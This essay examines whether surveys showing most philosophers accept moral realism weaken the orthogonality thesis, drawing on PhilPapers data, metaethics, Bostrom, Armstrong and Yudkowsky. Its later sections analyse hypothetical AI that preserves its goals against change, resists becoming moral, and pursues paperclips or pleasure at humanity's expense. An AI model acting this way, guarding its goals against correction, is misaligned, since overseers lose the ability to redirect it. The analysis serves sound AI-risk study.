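# Does majority acceptance of moral realism among philosophers undercut the orthogonality thesis?

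## The argument from philosophers' opinion to a moral superintelligence

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent, however intelligent it is, could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". His examples of possible goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi indefinitely and making as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximizer has since become the stock example.

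The orthogonality thesis matters to people who worry about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. If the thesis is true, intelligence alone does not ensure that such a mind will be wise or kind, so its builders have to get its goals right by some other means.

One objection to the thesis comes from moral philosophy. In surveys by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, most professional philosophers accept or lean toward moral realism, which is roughly the view that there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence would presumably discover and act on them, and so would abandon a goal like turning things into paperclips. The objection leads to the convergence claim, which is that any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to pursue what is morally right.

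### What the thesis claims

Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible. He adds in a footnote that it does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal. He also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at finding and carrying out ways to achieve whatever goals one has, so someone who plans a burglary flawlessly is reasoning well in this sense.

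The "more or less" allows for unusual exceptions. *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong's 2013 defence of the thesis, sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence (an agent that wants to be stupid would soon make itself so) and goals so complicated that merely checking them would severely impair the agent.

The thesis also comes in two strengths, which Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, separates. According to the weak form, making paperclips is a tractable problem, so somewhere in the space of possible designs there is an agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no special twist or defect: building it is no harder than its goal is tractable. To see the difference, imagine aliens who offer humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great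 many. If the strong form is right, an agent that simply wants paperclips could be at least as good at making them as a superintelligence that does it for the money. The strong form would be false if the first agent had to be a little dim, so as not to notice that paperclips are pointless. (The labels are not uniform. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, call the thesis strong if it holds in any environment and weak if it holds in some.)

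### Moral facts and moral motives

The objection relies on several terms from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether any are true. A version of an example that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to introduce moral motivation can illustrate them all. Suppose Ana has promised a friend a lift to the airport. On the morning of the flight, she thinks, "I ought to drive her."

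*Cognitivism* is the view that Ana's judgment is a belief, which can be true or false like her belief that the flight leaves at nine. A non-cognitivist thinks the judgment expresses something else, such as a commitment to keeping promises.

*Moral realism* adds that some of these judgments are true, and true independently of anyone's attitudes toward them. On this view, Ana ought to drive her friend even if everybody, including Ana, has stopped caring about promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), in its July 2026 revision, treats the independence clause as an extra that only some accounts include. The encyclopedia's entry on the opposing view, *Moral Anti-Realism*, calls realism without objectivity "minimal" and realism with it "robust". The argument about AI needs the robust version, because a moral truth that depended on human attitudes would not obviously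 apply to a machine whose attitudes were nothing like ours.

*Motivational internalism* and *motivational externalism* are views about how Ana's moral judgment relates to her motivation. Internalists think that if she sincerely judges that she ought to go, she necessarily has some motivation to go, though she may still be too lazy to do it. If she has no motivation at all, she has not really made the judgment. Externalists think the judgment motivates her only if she also has some relevant desire, such as a desire to do what is right. Without one, she could make exactly the same judgment and have no motivation to go. Philosophers call a person who sincerely makes moral judgments but is not motivated by them at all an *amoralist*, and they disagree about whether such a person is possible. *Conditional internalism*, a popular position in between, holds that the judgment necessarily motivates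 Ana if she is practically rational, which allows that she might not be motivated if she were severely depressed.

Realism concerns whether it is true that Ana should go, and internalism concerns the separate question of how accepting this affects her motivation.

### The argument in four premises

Put as strongly as possible, the argument from philosophers' opinion runs like this:

1. Most philosophers accept or lean toward moral realism, and their majority is evidence that realism is true.
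2. If realism is true, a superintelligence would find the moral facts.
3. An agent that finds the moral facts is motivated by them.
4. That motivation prevails over the agent's other goals.

So a superintelligence would come to pursue what is morally right.

*Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, an essay addressed to readers of a web forum where AI risk is a staple topic and confidence in moral anti-realism is common, clearly defends the first premise. It argues that philosophers have studied the question carefully, that most of them accept realism, and that a crowd of careful people tends to be wiser than any one of its critics. An outsider who is very sure that realism is false should therefore become less sure. That limited conclusion seems right, and the premise requires only that the majority count as some evidence.

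The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* states the remaining premises most plainly. It assumes moral realism and argues that, because intelligence is causally correlated with having true beliefs and moral facts are part of reality, more intelligent agents should tend to have truer moral beliefs. It adds that believing something is wrong is "a very good reason and motivator" for not doing it, so these agents' final goals will tend to match their moral beliefs.

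The post offers two defences of that last step, one much stronger than the other. On the stronger one, an ideally rational agent who judges something wrong thereby has a decisive reason not to adopt it as an end. On the weaker one, the judgement gives a sufficiently rational agent only some motivation, which other motivations could outweigh. This is why premises 3 and 4 need to be separate. Ana can feel the pull of her promise and still go back to sleep, and a paperclip maximizer might have a faint moral motive and still make paperclips.

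Arguments of this kind are older than the forum post, and not all of them start from what philosophers believe. Armstrong called the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally "a surprisingly common one". He cites A. Kornai, who built on Alan Gewirth's attempt to show that any agent who fails to respect the freedom and well-being of other agents is being inconsistent. He also mentions a proposal that certain moralities are attractors, meaning that any AI that began under mild constraints would drift toward them.

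Two opponents of the convergence claim have reconstructed the argument for it, and in both versions moral realism is only one of three conditions the argument needs. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the three together the "Moral Realism Tall Order": there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and any such agent that has learned it is compelled to act on it. (He calls the second condition "moral cognitivism", which is not the usual meaning of the term.) He doubts that all three hold, but concedes that if they do, most of his own case for stable, arbitrary goals fails. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung gives much the same conditions as realism, internalism and the denial of moral skepticism, the view that we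 cannot know moral truths.

### Would a superintelligence find the moral facts?

Häggström attributes a quick argument for premise 2 to the philosophers Müller and Cannon. By definition, a superintelligence outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Ethical reasoning is such a domain, so a superintelligence would be better at ethics than any human philosopher.

Häggström replies by distinguishing two possible meanings of "able to think about ethics." An agent may be able to consider whether killing all humans is bad, or it may be able to conclude that it is. The definition guarantees the first ability but not, by itself, the second, because a highly intelligent agent is also good at avoiding false beliefs, and whether "killing all humans is bad" is true depends on what "bad" means and on whether moral realism is correct. This does not refute premise 2, which assumes realism,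 but it does show that the definition does not explain how the agent would discover such a truth.

A better argument compares moral facts to mathematical ones. Robust moral facts can seem strange things to know about because nobody can see or weigh them, but the same is true of mathematical facts and of modal facts, which are facts about what is possible or necessary, such as that there cannot be a married bachelor. An AI capable of taking over the world would surely know facts of both these kinds. If it can learn them by thinking, it is hard to see why it could not learn moral truths the same way. In a recent version of the comparison, Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that a correct proof is correct whether a human, an AI or an extraterrestrial finds it, and that if moral truths are real in the same sense, humans and AIs have "a decent chance" of agreeing about them. She does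 not claim certainty, because it remains open what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them. Outside the AI debate, some realists also take mathematics and logic, rather than science, as the right model for moral knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Defenders of premise 2 can add that general intelligence tends to extend beyond the tasks it developed for. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people also use them for abstract physics and, if the realists are right, for ethics. A machine that reasoned superbly about everything except morality would need a special explanation. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested, in a passage that Dung quotes, that responsiveness to evidence and responsiveness to ethically relevant features may have a common basis, so that designers could not easily remove one without damaging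 the other.

The main objection to premise 2 is that objectivity concerns what makes a claim true, so a truth can be objective even if some minds could never discover it or be convinced by the evidence for it. For example, the number of dinosaurs alive on a particular day is an objective fact, but no one will ever know it.

Reasoning can remove contradictions among an agent's beliefs, but a false moral outlook need not contain any. Someone who holds that only paperclips matter does not seem to contradict himself, unlike someone who accepts a set of axioms but denies a theorem that follows from them. If that is how reasoning works, a mind that begins far from the moral truth might think for a very long time and end up with a more consistent version of the view it began with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates Hume's observation that no moral conclusion follows from non-moral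 premises alone. A machine could therefore know every physical and psychological fact and still need a moral premise to start from.

Realists can answer Hume that no set of non-biological premises entails a biological conclusion either, and nobody infers that biology is unknowable. They can also deny that reasoning only makes a thinker's existing views more consistent. On their view, reflection sometimes lets a thinker grasp a new truth directly, as people seem to do with the basic laws of logic, and a smarter thinker would do it more often. Much of the disagreement over premise 2 is about whether intelligence includes this capacity for moral insight. If it does, the premise is plausible. If intelligence only makes a thinker more coherent and better at prediction, the moral views it reaches depend on the ones it started with.

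The comparison with mathematics seems to show that being abstract does not make a truth unknowable, but it does not show that moral truths would persuade every mind, whatever its starting point. Premise 2 looks much more plausible for a machine that learned from human writing, and so began with many human moral premises, than for every possible mind.

### Two meanings of "undercut"

Whether that difference matters depends on how a critic tries to undercut the orthogonality thesis. One way is to show that it is false. The weak form claims only that superintelligent agents with bad final goals are possible, so one possible agent with a given bad goal makes it true for that goal. To refute it, the critic needs premises 2 to 4 to hold for every possible superintelligence, so premises hedged with words like "tends to" are not enough. The forum post, despite its title, concedes that its argument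 does not work against the weak form. Its stated target is Armstrong's formulation, that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals, and it concludes only that superintelligent agents are "very likely" to be moral. The strong form is easier to attack. It would be false if a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could exist only with a carefully engineered moral blind spot, even though the weak form would still be true.

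A critic might instead argue that the systems people actually build are less likely to have bad goals, which is the question most people care about. Tendencies matter to this argument. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the usual arguments for orthogonality for establishing only a very weak thesis about theoretical possibility. Dung grants that a superintelligence that was very likely but not necessarily moral would be compatible with Bostrom's wording, but writes that it would still undermine the case for existential risk from AI.

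Häggström concludes that uncertainty about the Moral Realism Tall Order should reduce one's estimate of the risk, though not to zero. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a superintelligence has no chance of bad goals if the whole argument is sound and a 50% chance if it is not, and that premises 2, 3 and 4 each have a 70% chance of holding, given realism and the premises before them. Someone who thinks realism is as likely as not should then put the chance of bad goals at about 41%. If the opinion of philosophers persuades her to raise her confidence in realism to 70%, the figure drops to 38%. The effect is small because the survey bears on only one of the four premises. It would be larger if the other three were more probable.

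Goals that are good in this sense also don't guarantee human safety. Häggström cites an example from Bostrom in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only the balance of pleasure over pain matters. A superintelligence that acted on this view would have strong reason to convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

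## What the PhilPapers surveys found and what they can support

The claim that most philosophers are moral realists comes from two online surveys of the profession, in 2009 and 2020. For the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers report in *What do philosophers believe?* (2014) that they invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments, and 931 (47.2%) completed it. Sixty-two of the departments were in the United States and 18 were in the United Kingdom. Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge a strong bias toward analytic philosophy, the style that dominates English-speaking universities.

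Each of the 30 questions consisted of little more than labels, such as "Meta-ethics: moral realism or moral anti-realism?" Respondents could accept a view, lean toward it, or choose another answer, such as "agnostic", "accept both" or "the question is too unclear to answer". Bourget and Chalmers admitted that many of the labels were ambiguous, but thought longer descriptions would only introduce new ambiguities.

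According to PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*, 525 of the 931 respondents (56.4%) accepted or leaned toward moral realism, 258 (27.7%) accepted or leaned toward anti-realism, and 148 gave some other answer. Respondents were much more divided on moral motivation. On that question, 325 (34.9%) chose internalism, 277 (29.8%) chose externalism, and the largest group, 329 (35.3%), took neither side.

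The 2020 survey went to a much wider group of 7,685 philosophers. The group included regular faculty at departments of all ranks in six English-speaking countries, along with philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62.1% accept or lean toward moral realism and 26.1% toward anti-realism. Among the 1,429 who gave an answer on moral motivation, 41.0% favour internalism and 39.3% externalism. The other 356 respondents, a fifth of the total, skipped that question or said they did not know the issue well enough, compared with 66 for the question about realism.

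### Comparing 2009 with 2020

The headline figures for realism and internalism are each about six points higher in 2020 than in 2009, but these differences do not show how much support changed. The 2020 population is much broader, and its members could more easily endorse several answers at once. The percentages also have different denominators, because the 2009 figures count people who skipped a question or did not know the issue as "other", while the 2020 figures leave them out. This has a large effect on the internalism figure because so many people were left out. The 586 internalists of 2020 are 41.0% of those who answered but only 32.8% of all respondents, which is slightly less than in 2009.

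For a fair comparison, PhilPapers uses the 2020 answers from 100 departments similar to the original 99. It counts only people who endorsed a single view, and it treats skipped questions the same way in both years. Only the first two columns of figures in the table below are comparable.

| Accept or lean toward | 2009 (931 people) | 2020, comparable departments (648 people) | 2020, everyone who answered |
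|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% | 62.1% |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7% | 25.8% | 26.1% |
| Cognitivism | 65.7% | 63.4% | 69.3% |
| Non-cognitivism | 17.0% | 17.6% | 20.7% |
| Motivational internalism | 34.9% | 29.6% | 41.0% |
| Motivational externalism | 29.8% | 33.2% | 39.3% |

On this basis, realism gained a little, and externalism overtook internalism as the more popular view of moral motivation. That was one of the largest shifts on any question in the survey, but externalism's lead in the comparable departments was only about 215 people to 192, which could be chance. The philosophers who answered in both years split evenly each time, with 34.7% on each side in 2009 and 32.6% in 2020, so the shift probably comes more from a change in who answered than from people changing their minds.

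The profession therefore looks about evenly divided on internalism, with more than a third of philosophers taking neither side. In 2020, 16.7% of respondents from the comparable departments did not know the issue well enough to answer, 9.7% were undecided and 5.1% found the question too unclear (PhilPapers, *Moral motivation*).

### How solid the realist majority is

More than three quarters of the philosophers invited in 2020 did not complete the survey, and those who did were not a random sample. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology responded at about one and a half times the rate expected from their numbers, and women responded less often than men. Reweighting the answers for gender and specialization changes the results only slightly, lowering support for realism from 59.8% of all respondents to 57.7% and raising support for internalism from 32.8% to 33.8%.

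Reweighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. For example, anti-realists may be more likely to find such surveys silly and ignore them. But realists led anti-realists by almost 35 points among respondents, so the two camps would be equal in the whole population only if non-respondents were very different and favoured anti-realism by about 10 points. Religious belief does not explain the majority either. Carini's *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* reports that 59% of the atheist philosophers in the 2020 survey were moral realists.

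The majority's beliefs are less clear, because "moral realism" covers several views. In 2020, 1,024 people answered another question, labeled "Morality", which offered five positions. Some endorsed more than one.

- Naturalist realism got 31.6%. On this view, moral facts are natural facts, for example facts about what makes people flourish.
- Non-naturalism got 26.6%. It holds that moral facts are real but are not the kind of fact that science studies.
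- Constructivism got 20.8%. It holds that moral truths depend in some way on the attitudes or reasoning of agents, often idealized ones.
- Expressivism, a form of non-cognitivism, got 10.6%.
- Error theory got 5.3%. It holds that moral judgments are beliefs, but that they are all false.

Naturalist realism and non-naturalism most clearly fit the robust realism that the argument about AI needs. Between 52% and 58% of those who answered endorsed at least one of them, which is a smaller majority than the 62.1% for moral realism. The gap may partly come from who chose to answer, since most people saw this question only if they volunteered for extra ones. Some constructivists probably also call themselves realists when the only alternative is anti-realism.

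### How many philosophers hold both views

The argument requires both realism and the premise that finding the moral facts motivates an agent, which is in effect internalism applied to a superintelligence. Its natural supporters are therefore the philosophers who accept both realism and internalism.

The published totals don't show how many respondents were both moral realists and internalists, but they set an upper limit. In 2009, only 325 of the 931 respondents were internalists, so even if all of them were also realists, at most 34.9% of respondents held both views. If the answers to the two questions were unrelated, 56.4% of the internalists would be realists, or about 183 people (19.7% of respondents).

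Realists were noticeably more likely than other respondents to be externalists, so fewer of them were internalists than one would expect by chance, which is a problem for the argument. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* lists a correlation of 0.19 between realism and externalism, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Bourget and Chalmers illustrate a correlation of about that size with another pair of questions from the survey, where 70.2% of non-cognitivists were naturalists about philosophy, compared with 51.7% of cognitivists.

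A rough calculation that treats each question as a choice between two sides lowers the estimate from 183 people to about 160. This figure may be a little too low, because people who take a side on one question in metaethics are probably more likely to take a side on another. If everyone with a view about motivation also had a view about realism, the estimate would be about 190. The share who held both views was therefore roughly 17% to 20%.

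The 2020 figures are similar. At most 586 of the 1,785 respondents (32.8%) could be both moral realists and internalists, because only 586 were internalists. If the answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 350 respondents (19.6%) would be both.

The forum post *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis* addresses the same question using individual answers instead of totals. Its script downloaded the profiles of respondents to the 2009 survey who had made their answers public, and discarded anyone who gave an "other" answer about realism, cognitivism or motivation. It counted the rest as accepting the orthogonality thesis unless they were realists, cognitivists and internalists all at once. By this count, 66% of philosophers with a "knowable opinion" accept the thesis.

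That leaves 34% who held all three views. This is well above the 20% estimated from the totals, mainly because the script discarded the undecided. At most 602 of the 931 faculty members took a side on all three questions. If 34% of those 602 held all three views, they would make up about 22% of the 931.

It is much more doubtful that the other 66% accept the orthogonality thesis, and the post's readers explained why. One pointed out that philosophers may hold inconsistent views. Another said someone can reject the thesis without accepting realism or internalism, which would make 66% too high, and gave the example of Nick Land, a writer who thinks the only real purposes are drives that are useful for almost any goal, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. A constructivist who thinks morality binds every rational agent might also reject the thesis.

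Other objections give reason to think that 66% is too low. The argument's second premise is that a powerful AI would come to believe the moral truth, and realism and internalism together do not imply this. A philosopher who calls herself an internalist may also have been thinking only of humans. The author accepted several of these objections and said that the correct figure could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. That range is a guess, so the post gives little reason to think that philosophers endorse the orthogonality thesis. Its 66% is better read as the share of this self-selected group whose answers did not commit them to the premises of one argument against the thesis.

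One result from the 2020 survey gives critics of the orthogonality thesis more support. On a question about practical reason, 38.7% of those who answered favoured an Aristotelian view, 30.6% a Humean view and 18.9% a Kantian view. Humeans think that agents use reason to work out how to get what they already want. Kantians think that reason itself constrains what any rational agent may do, and Aristotelians tie reason to living well. If the orthogonality thesis required the Humean view, most respondents would hold a view incompatible with it.

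But the thesis does not require it, because by "intelligence" Bostrom means only something like instrumental rationality. A Kantian can agree that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible and add that it would be deeply irrational. The result matters more for a critic who thinks real intelligence must include being reasonable about ends, since many philosophers seem to share that broader idea of reason.

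### What a majority of philosophers is evidence for

Bourget and Chalmers discuss, but do not endorse, the case for treating their survey results as evidence about the answers to philosophical questions. The case is that philosophers have spent years thinking about these questions, and people treat scientists' views on evolution or climate change as strong evidence. Bourget and Chalmers do not endorse the comparison with science, because philosophers arguably converge less over time than scientists do. They again declined to make the claim when they published the 2020 results. Respondents had mixed views of philosophical progress: 41.7% thought there had been a lot, 46.6% a little and 3.8% none.

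A majority is also weaker evidence when its members did not reach their views independently. Philosophers at leading departments have often studied together and read many of the same books. If a bad argument for realism became popular in graduate schools, it could persuade hundreds of people, and their agreement would add little evidence beyond the argument itself.

Most of the respondents don't specialize in metaethics, but on the two questions that matter most here, realism and motivation, the 2020 survey found no statistically significant difference between specialists and everyone else. The specialists' answers therefore don't overturn the realist majority or strengthen it much, and they don't settle the dispute about internalism. Specialists did differ from other philosophers on some other questions. Leaving aside "other" answers, 83.0% of them were cognitivists, against 76.8% of non-specialists.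 They were more likely to be non-naturalists (39.2% against 28.5%), but also more likely to be expressivists (16.3% against 11.3%).

Specialists' opinions are also hard to interpret, because people choose their specialties. In the same survey, 78% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying the arguments may have convinced some of them, but many probably chose the field because they already believed in God. Something similar could be true of people who spend their careers on moral facts.

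Neither survey included a question about whether intelligence limits an agent's goals. The 2020 survey had one about whether future AI systems could be conscious, but the question about moral motivation did not mention machines, and most respondents probably had people in mind. Strictly, internalism is a claim about anyone who makes a moral judgment, so a consistent internalist should apply it to a machine that makes one. But a respondent who chose "internalism" because normal people usually care about doing what they think is right has not taken a position on machines. This is less of a problem for realism, since robust moral truths would hold for machines too.

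The majority is still some evidence for moral realism, and *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* is right that it should make a confident anti-realist less sure. Philosophers might all be making the same mistake, but an outsider might also be mistaken and has usually spent less time checking for errors.

How much the majority should raise an outsider's confidence in realism depends on how much more likely such a majority would be if realism were true than if it were false. An outsider who starts at 50% should move to 60% if she thinks the majority is 1.5 times as likely if realism is true, and to 70% if she thinks it is about 2.3 times as likely. The smaller shift seems easier to defend, given how slowly philosophers converge and how much they influence one another.

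She should give philosophers' opinions the same weight whether or not they are convenient. Philosophers are split almost evenly on internalism, so deferring to them would leave her about 50% confident in it. Even if she became 70% confident in realism and treated the two questions as independent, she would see only a 35% chance that both views are true. The correlation between realism and externalism suggests that philosophers themselves would put that chance lower.

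## The standard reply: moral facts need not motivate

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis usually grant that there are moral facts and that a superintelligence would find them, but deny premise 3, that finding them motivates the agent. This is motivational externalism applied to machines. Philosophers originally argued for externalism by thinking about people.

### The case for externalism

David Brink, a moral realist, gave a well-known argument in the 1980s that moral judgments need not motivate. He distinguished the skeptic who doubts that there are any moral facts from the amoralist, who accepts that some things are wrong and asks why he should care. The amoralist's question seems to make sense, since people try to answer it and don't accuse him of contradicting himself. But if moral judgments necessarily brought motivation with them, an amoralist would be as impossible as a married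 bachelor, and his question would not need an answer.

Internalists often reply, following R. M. Hare, that the amoralist uses moral words in "inverted commas". When he calls stealing wrong, he means only that other people call it wrong. Brink accepted that some people talk this way but thought we can imagine an amoralist who does not. Suppose a man's neighbours all think it is fine to cheat foreigners. He thinks it is wrong, so he can't just be reporting their opinion. He cheats foreigners anyway, without any reluctance. Externalists think such a man is possible, but internalists think this description of him is incomplete.

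Michael Stocker's *Desiring the Bad* (1979) relies on more familiar cases. Tiredness, despair or depression can remove a person's motivation to do what she believes is good without removing the belief. If Ana became severely depressed, she might believe as firmly as ever that she ought to drive her friend to the airport but have no inclination to get out of bed. Stocker also describes a politician who once worked hard to help suffering people all over the world. He knows he could still do a lot for them, but he now cares only about his family and friends.

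The depression cases are good evidence against the view that moral judgments always motivate. They are less useful to a defender of the orthogonality thesis, because conditional internalists already allow for them, and nobody expects a superintelligence to be too depressed to act. The defender needs an agent that reasons well about what to do but remains indifferent to morality. The politician comes closer to this description. The amoralist fits it fully, but internalists deny that an amoralist is possible.

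Externalists also have to explain why moral belief and motivation usually go together. They answer that almost everyone wants, at least a little, to do what is right or to avoid hurting others. Evolution and upbringing can account for these desires. If that is the whole explanation, whether a machine that knows the moral facts cares about them depends on how its builders made it.

### A paperclip maximizer considers a new goal

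Imagine a superintelligent paperclip maximizer that knows that killing is wrong and that its plans will kill many people. It can rewrite its own code, and it considers replacing its goal with the goal of doing what is right.

The maximizer compares the two futures by the standard it has, which is its present goal. Suppose it expects to make a hundred billion billion paperclips if it keeps this goal and only a billion if it changes, since a moral agent would make no more than people could use. Measured in paperclips, keeping the goal is a hundred billion times better. The maximizer can see that changing its goal would be morally better, but unless that fact affects the number of paperclips, it has no bearing on the decision.

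*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* gives the same reasoning for a machine that considers switching from paperclips to thumbtacks. Bostrom calls an agent's tendency to protect its present goals "goal-content integrity" and explains that the agent is more likely to achieve those goals if its future self still has them. Arbital gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and knows that he would kill some if he took it. The maximizer refuses to become moral for the same kind of reason.

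An agent may still have reason to change its goals in some cases. A paperclip maximizer surrounded by powerful rivals might come to genuinely value their welfare so that they could trust its promises, if the resulting deals would produce more paperclips. Bostrom adds that an agent might have preferences about what its own goals should be, or might discard part of a goal that took up too much storage. In all these cases the agent judges the change by its existing goals, and nothing guarantees that the new goals will be moral ones.

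People seem to be less protective of their goals. Bostrom's example is someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, knowing that she will come to love the child for its own sake. He suggests that she may already want to become a person who cares about someone in this way, or may want the experience of being a parent. Her decision would then fit the pattern, though it is also possible that human goals are less settled than a paperclip maximizer's.

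The goal-preservation argument does not refute internalism, because it works only if the maximizer cares about nothing but paperclips when it decides whether to change its goals. If internalism is true, the maximizer's belief that killing is wrong has already given it a second motive, and it would judge the change by both. The argument does work against critics who accept that moral beliefs need not motivate but still expect a clever agent to choose moral goals on reflection. An agent with no moral motive has no reason to give itself one, unless doing so serves something it already wants.

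It also does not follow that every goal would be equally stable. According to Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took seriously the possibility that powerful AI systems could stably hold only some kinds of goals, perhaps ones about their own sensory data. If so, the orthogonality thesis would be partly false, but the stable goals might not include human-friendly ones.

### Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence

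Hume thought that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire. If he was right, and moral judgments are beliefs, the maximizer can learn that killing is wrong without gaining any motive to stop. Bostrom says Hume's view would support the orthogonality thesis, but he does not want the thesis to depend on it. He therefore has to deal with what the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) calls the "motivating belief objection", which generalizes premises 2 and 3 to any true belief that necessarily motivates whoever holds it.

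Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could survive if Hume was wrong, and they deny different premises.

- The maximizer might have an overriding desire for paperclips, so that its moral motive was too weak to change what it did. Premise 4 would be false.
- High intelligence might not bring the kind of belief that motivates. The maximizer would then "know" that killing is wrong only in some thinner sense, such as being able to predict what moral philosophers will say about it. Premise 2 would be false.
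- The maximizer might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires. Premise 3 would then have nothing to apply to, because the machine would not hold moral beliefs at all.

He then goes further and supposes, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts that any fully rational agent would comprehend, and that nobody could fully comprehend them without being motivated to act on them. He argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true, because an agent might have excellent instrumental rationality but lack whatever else it needs to be fully rational or to comprehend those facts.

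This works because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only instrumental rationality. His example is a character from Derek Parfit who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those on Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes he minds pain as much as anyone, but in advance he would always choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still plan very well. He could find the best surgeon in the country, negotiate a lower price for an operation without anaesthetic and book it for a Tuesday.

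A realist can therefore accept Bostrom's thesis, and so can an internalist who thinks a paperclip maximizer does not really understand what is wrong with killing. Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can be powerful whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

But this definition of intelligence makes the thesis less ambitious than it sounds, because it leaves out the broader sense of intelligence that includes being reasonable about ends. It also fits awkwardly with the definition of superintelligence, since a machine that cannot comprehend moral facts seems to fall short in ethics. Müller and Cannon base an objection on this mismatch.

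Bostrom also claims only that the thesis "could still be true" under these conditions. He does not show that an agent could lack moral comprehension and still excel at everything else. If moral understanding is as hard to separate from other abilities as Railton suggests, and if it always motivates decisively, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would need a special gap in its moral understanding. That would be a problem for the strong form of the thesis but not the weak form.

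### Armstrong on what people could build

Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is obviously related to moral realism, but he mostly avoids metaethics because philosophers disagree about what realism means and cannot currently settle the matter by experiment. He asks instead which motivations people could actually code into an AI, and he treats this as a mainly empirical question. He hopes the answer will help show which kinds of agents are susceptible to moral arguments. Nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block the explosion because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

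He also defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's. It covers only highly intelligent agents, which he says can exist with more or less any final goal, apart from the exceptions he sets aside. He says his arguments make this more likely for agents that humans could build, but do not prove it. For those agents, he aims for the weaker conclusion that high intelligence constrains goals very little.

Armstrong's main argument is that anyone who denies the thesis has to accept extraordinarily strong claims. If no efficient agent in the real world could have a goal such as making paperclips, then a designer with unlimited intelligence who tried to create such an agent would fail. So would a human society that had a million years, vast resources and a powerful being threatening to destroy it if it did not succeed. No reinforcement learning or evolutionary pressure could produce the agent either.

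As Armstrong admits, though, most of the items on his list follow from the claim that no such agent can exist. If a critic has a good reason to believe that claim, what follows from it should not worry her. People who think perpetual motion is impossible are not troubled to learn that a million years of engineering would not achieve it. The list is more effective against someone who just assumes that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality. That seems to be its purpose, since Armstrong writes in a forum version of the paper that it succeeds if it forces such people to offer positive arguments.

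A further argument, which is harder to dismiss, involves an oracle. In Armstrong's sense, this is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a particular action. Suppose the paperclip maximizer is only as intelligent as a human but has access to an oracle. It repeatedly asks which of its possible plans would produce the most paperclips and carries out the best one. Both may know that killing is wrong, but that knowledge doesn't change which plan would produce the most paperclips. Together they therefore behave like a superintelligence that wants paperclips.

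A defender of the convergence claim might reply that the oracle would care about what is right and refuse to help. She would then have to believe that nobody could build a superintelligence that just answers questions accurately. She might instead say that the maximizer and the oracle are not a single intelligent agent, so they are not a counterexample. That reply may save the convergence claim, but the combination would be just as dangerous.

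Armstrong makes a similar point about self-improvement. A human-level paperclip maximizer that makes itself smarter will want to keep its goal, because losing it would mean fewer paperclips. If all superintelligences converge on the same morality, every attempt to keep the goal must fail, even when the maximizer knows the danger and does all it can to prevent it. Internalism would explain this failure if greater intelligence always brought moral knowledge and the resulting motive always overrode the original goal. Without such an explanation, it is hard to see why a machine that can redesign its own mind could never find a way to preserve its goal.

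If Armstrong's conclusion is right and moral realism is true, at least one of premises 2 to 4 must be false for some superintelligences. Armstrong does not say which, so a realist can accept his conclusion and choose which to reject.

### Yudkowsky on minds that no argument moves

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, an essay from June 2008, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that for any argument, however convincing, some possible mind would not accept it. He reasons that a mind is a physical system and agreeing with an argument is a physical event, so if one system responds to the argument by agreeing, it should be possible to specify another that responds differently. He imagines a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts to indicate assent. However good the argument, a tiny grey man hidden underneath could climb out at the right moment and set the output to −3 volts.

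If this is right, even a perfect proof that killing is wrong would leave some possible minds unconvinced. But so would a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, and it would be strange to conclude from this that a superintelligence might be very bad at arithmetic. The orthogonality entry on Arbital, which Yudkowsky edited with others, acknowledges this problem. A skeptic can say that minds that reject arithmetic are possible but would be weak or defective, and that the same is true of minds that reject morality.

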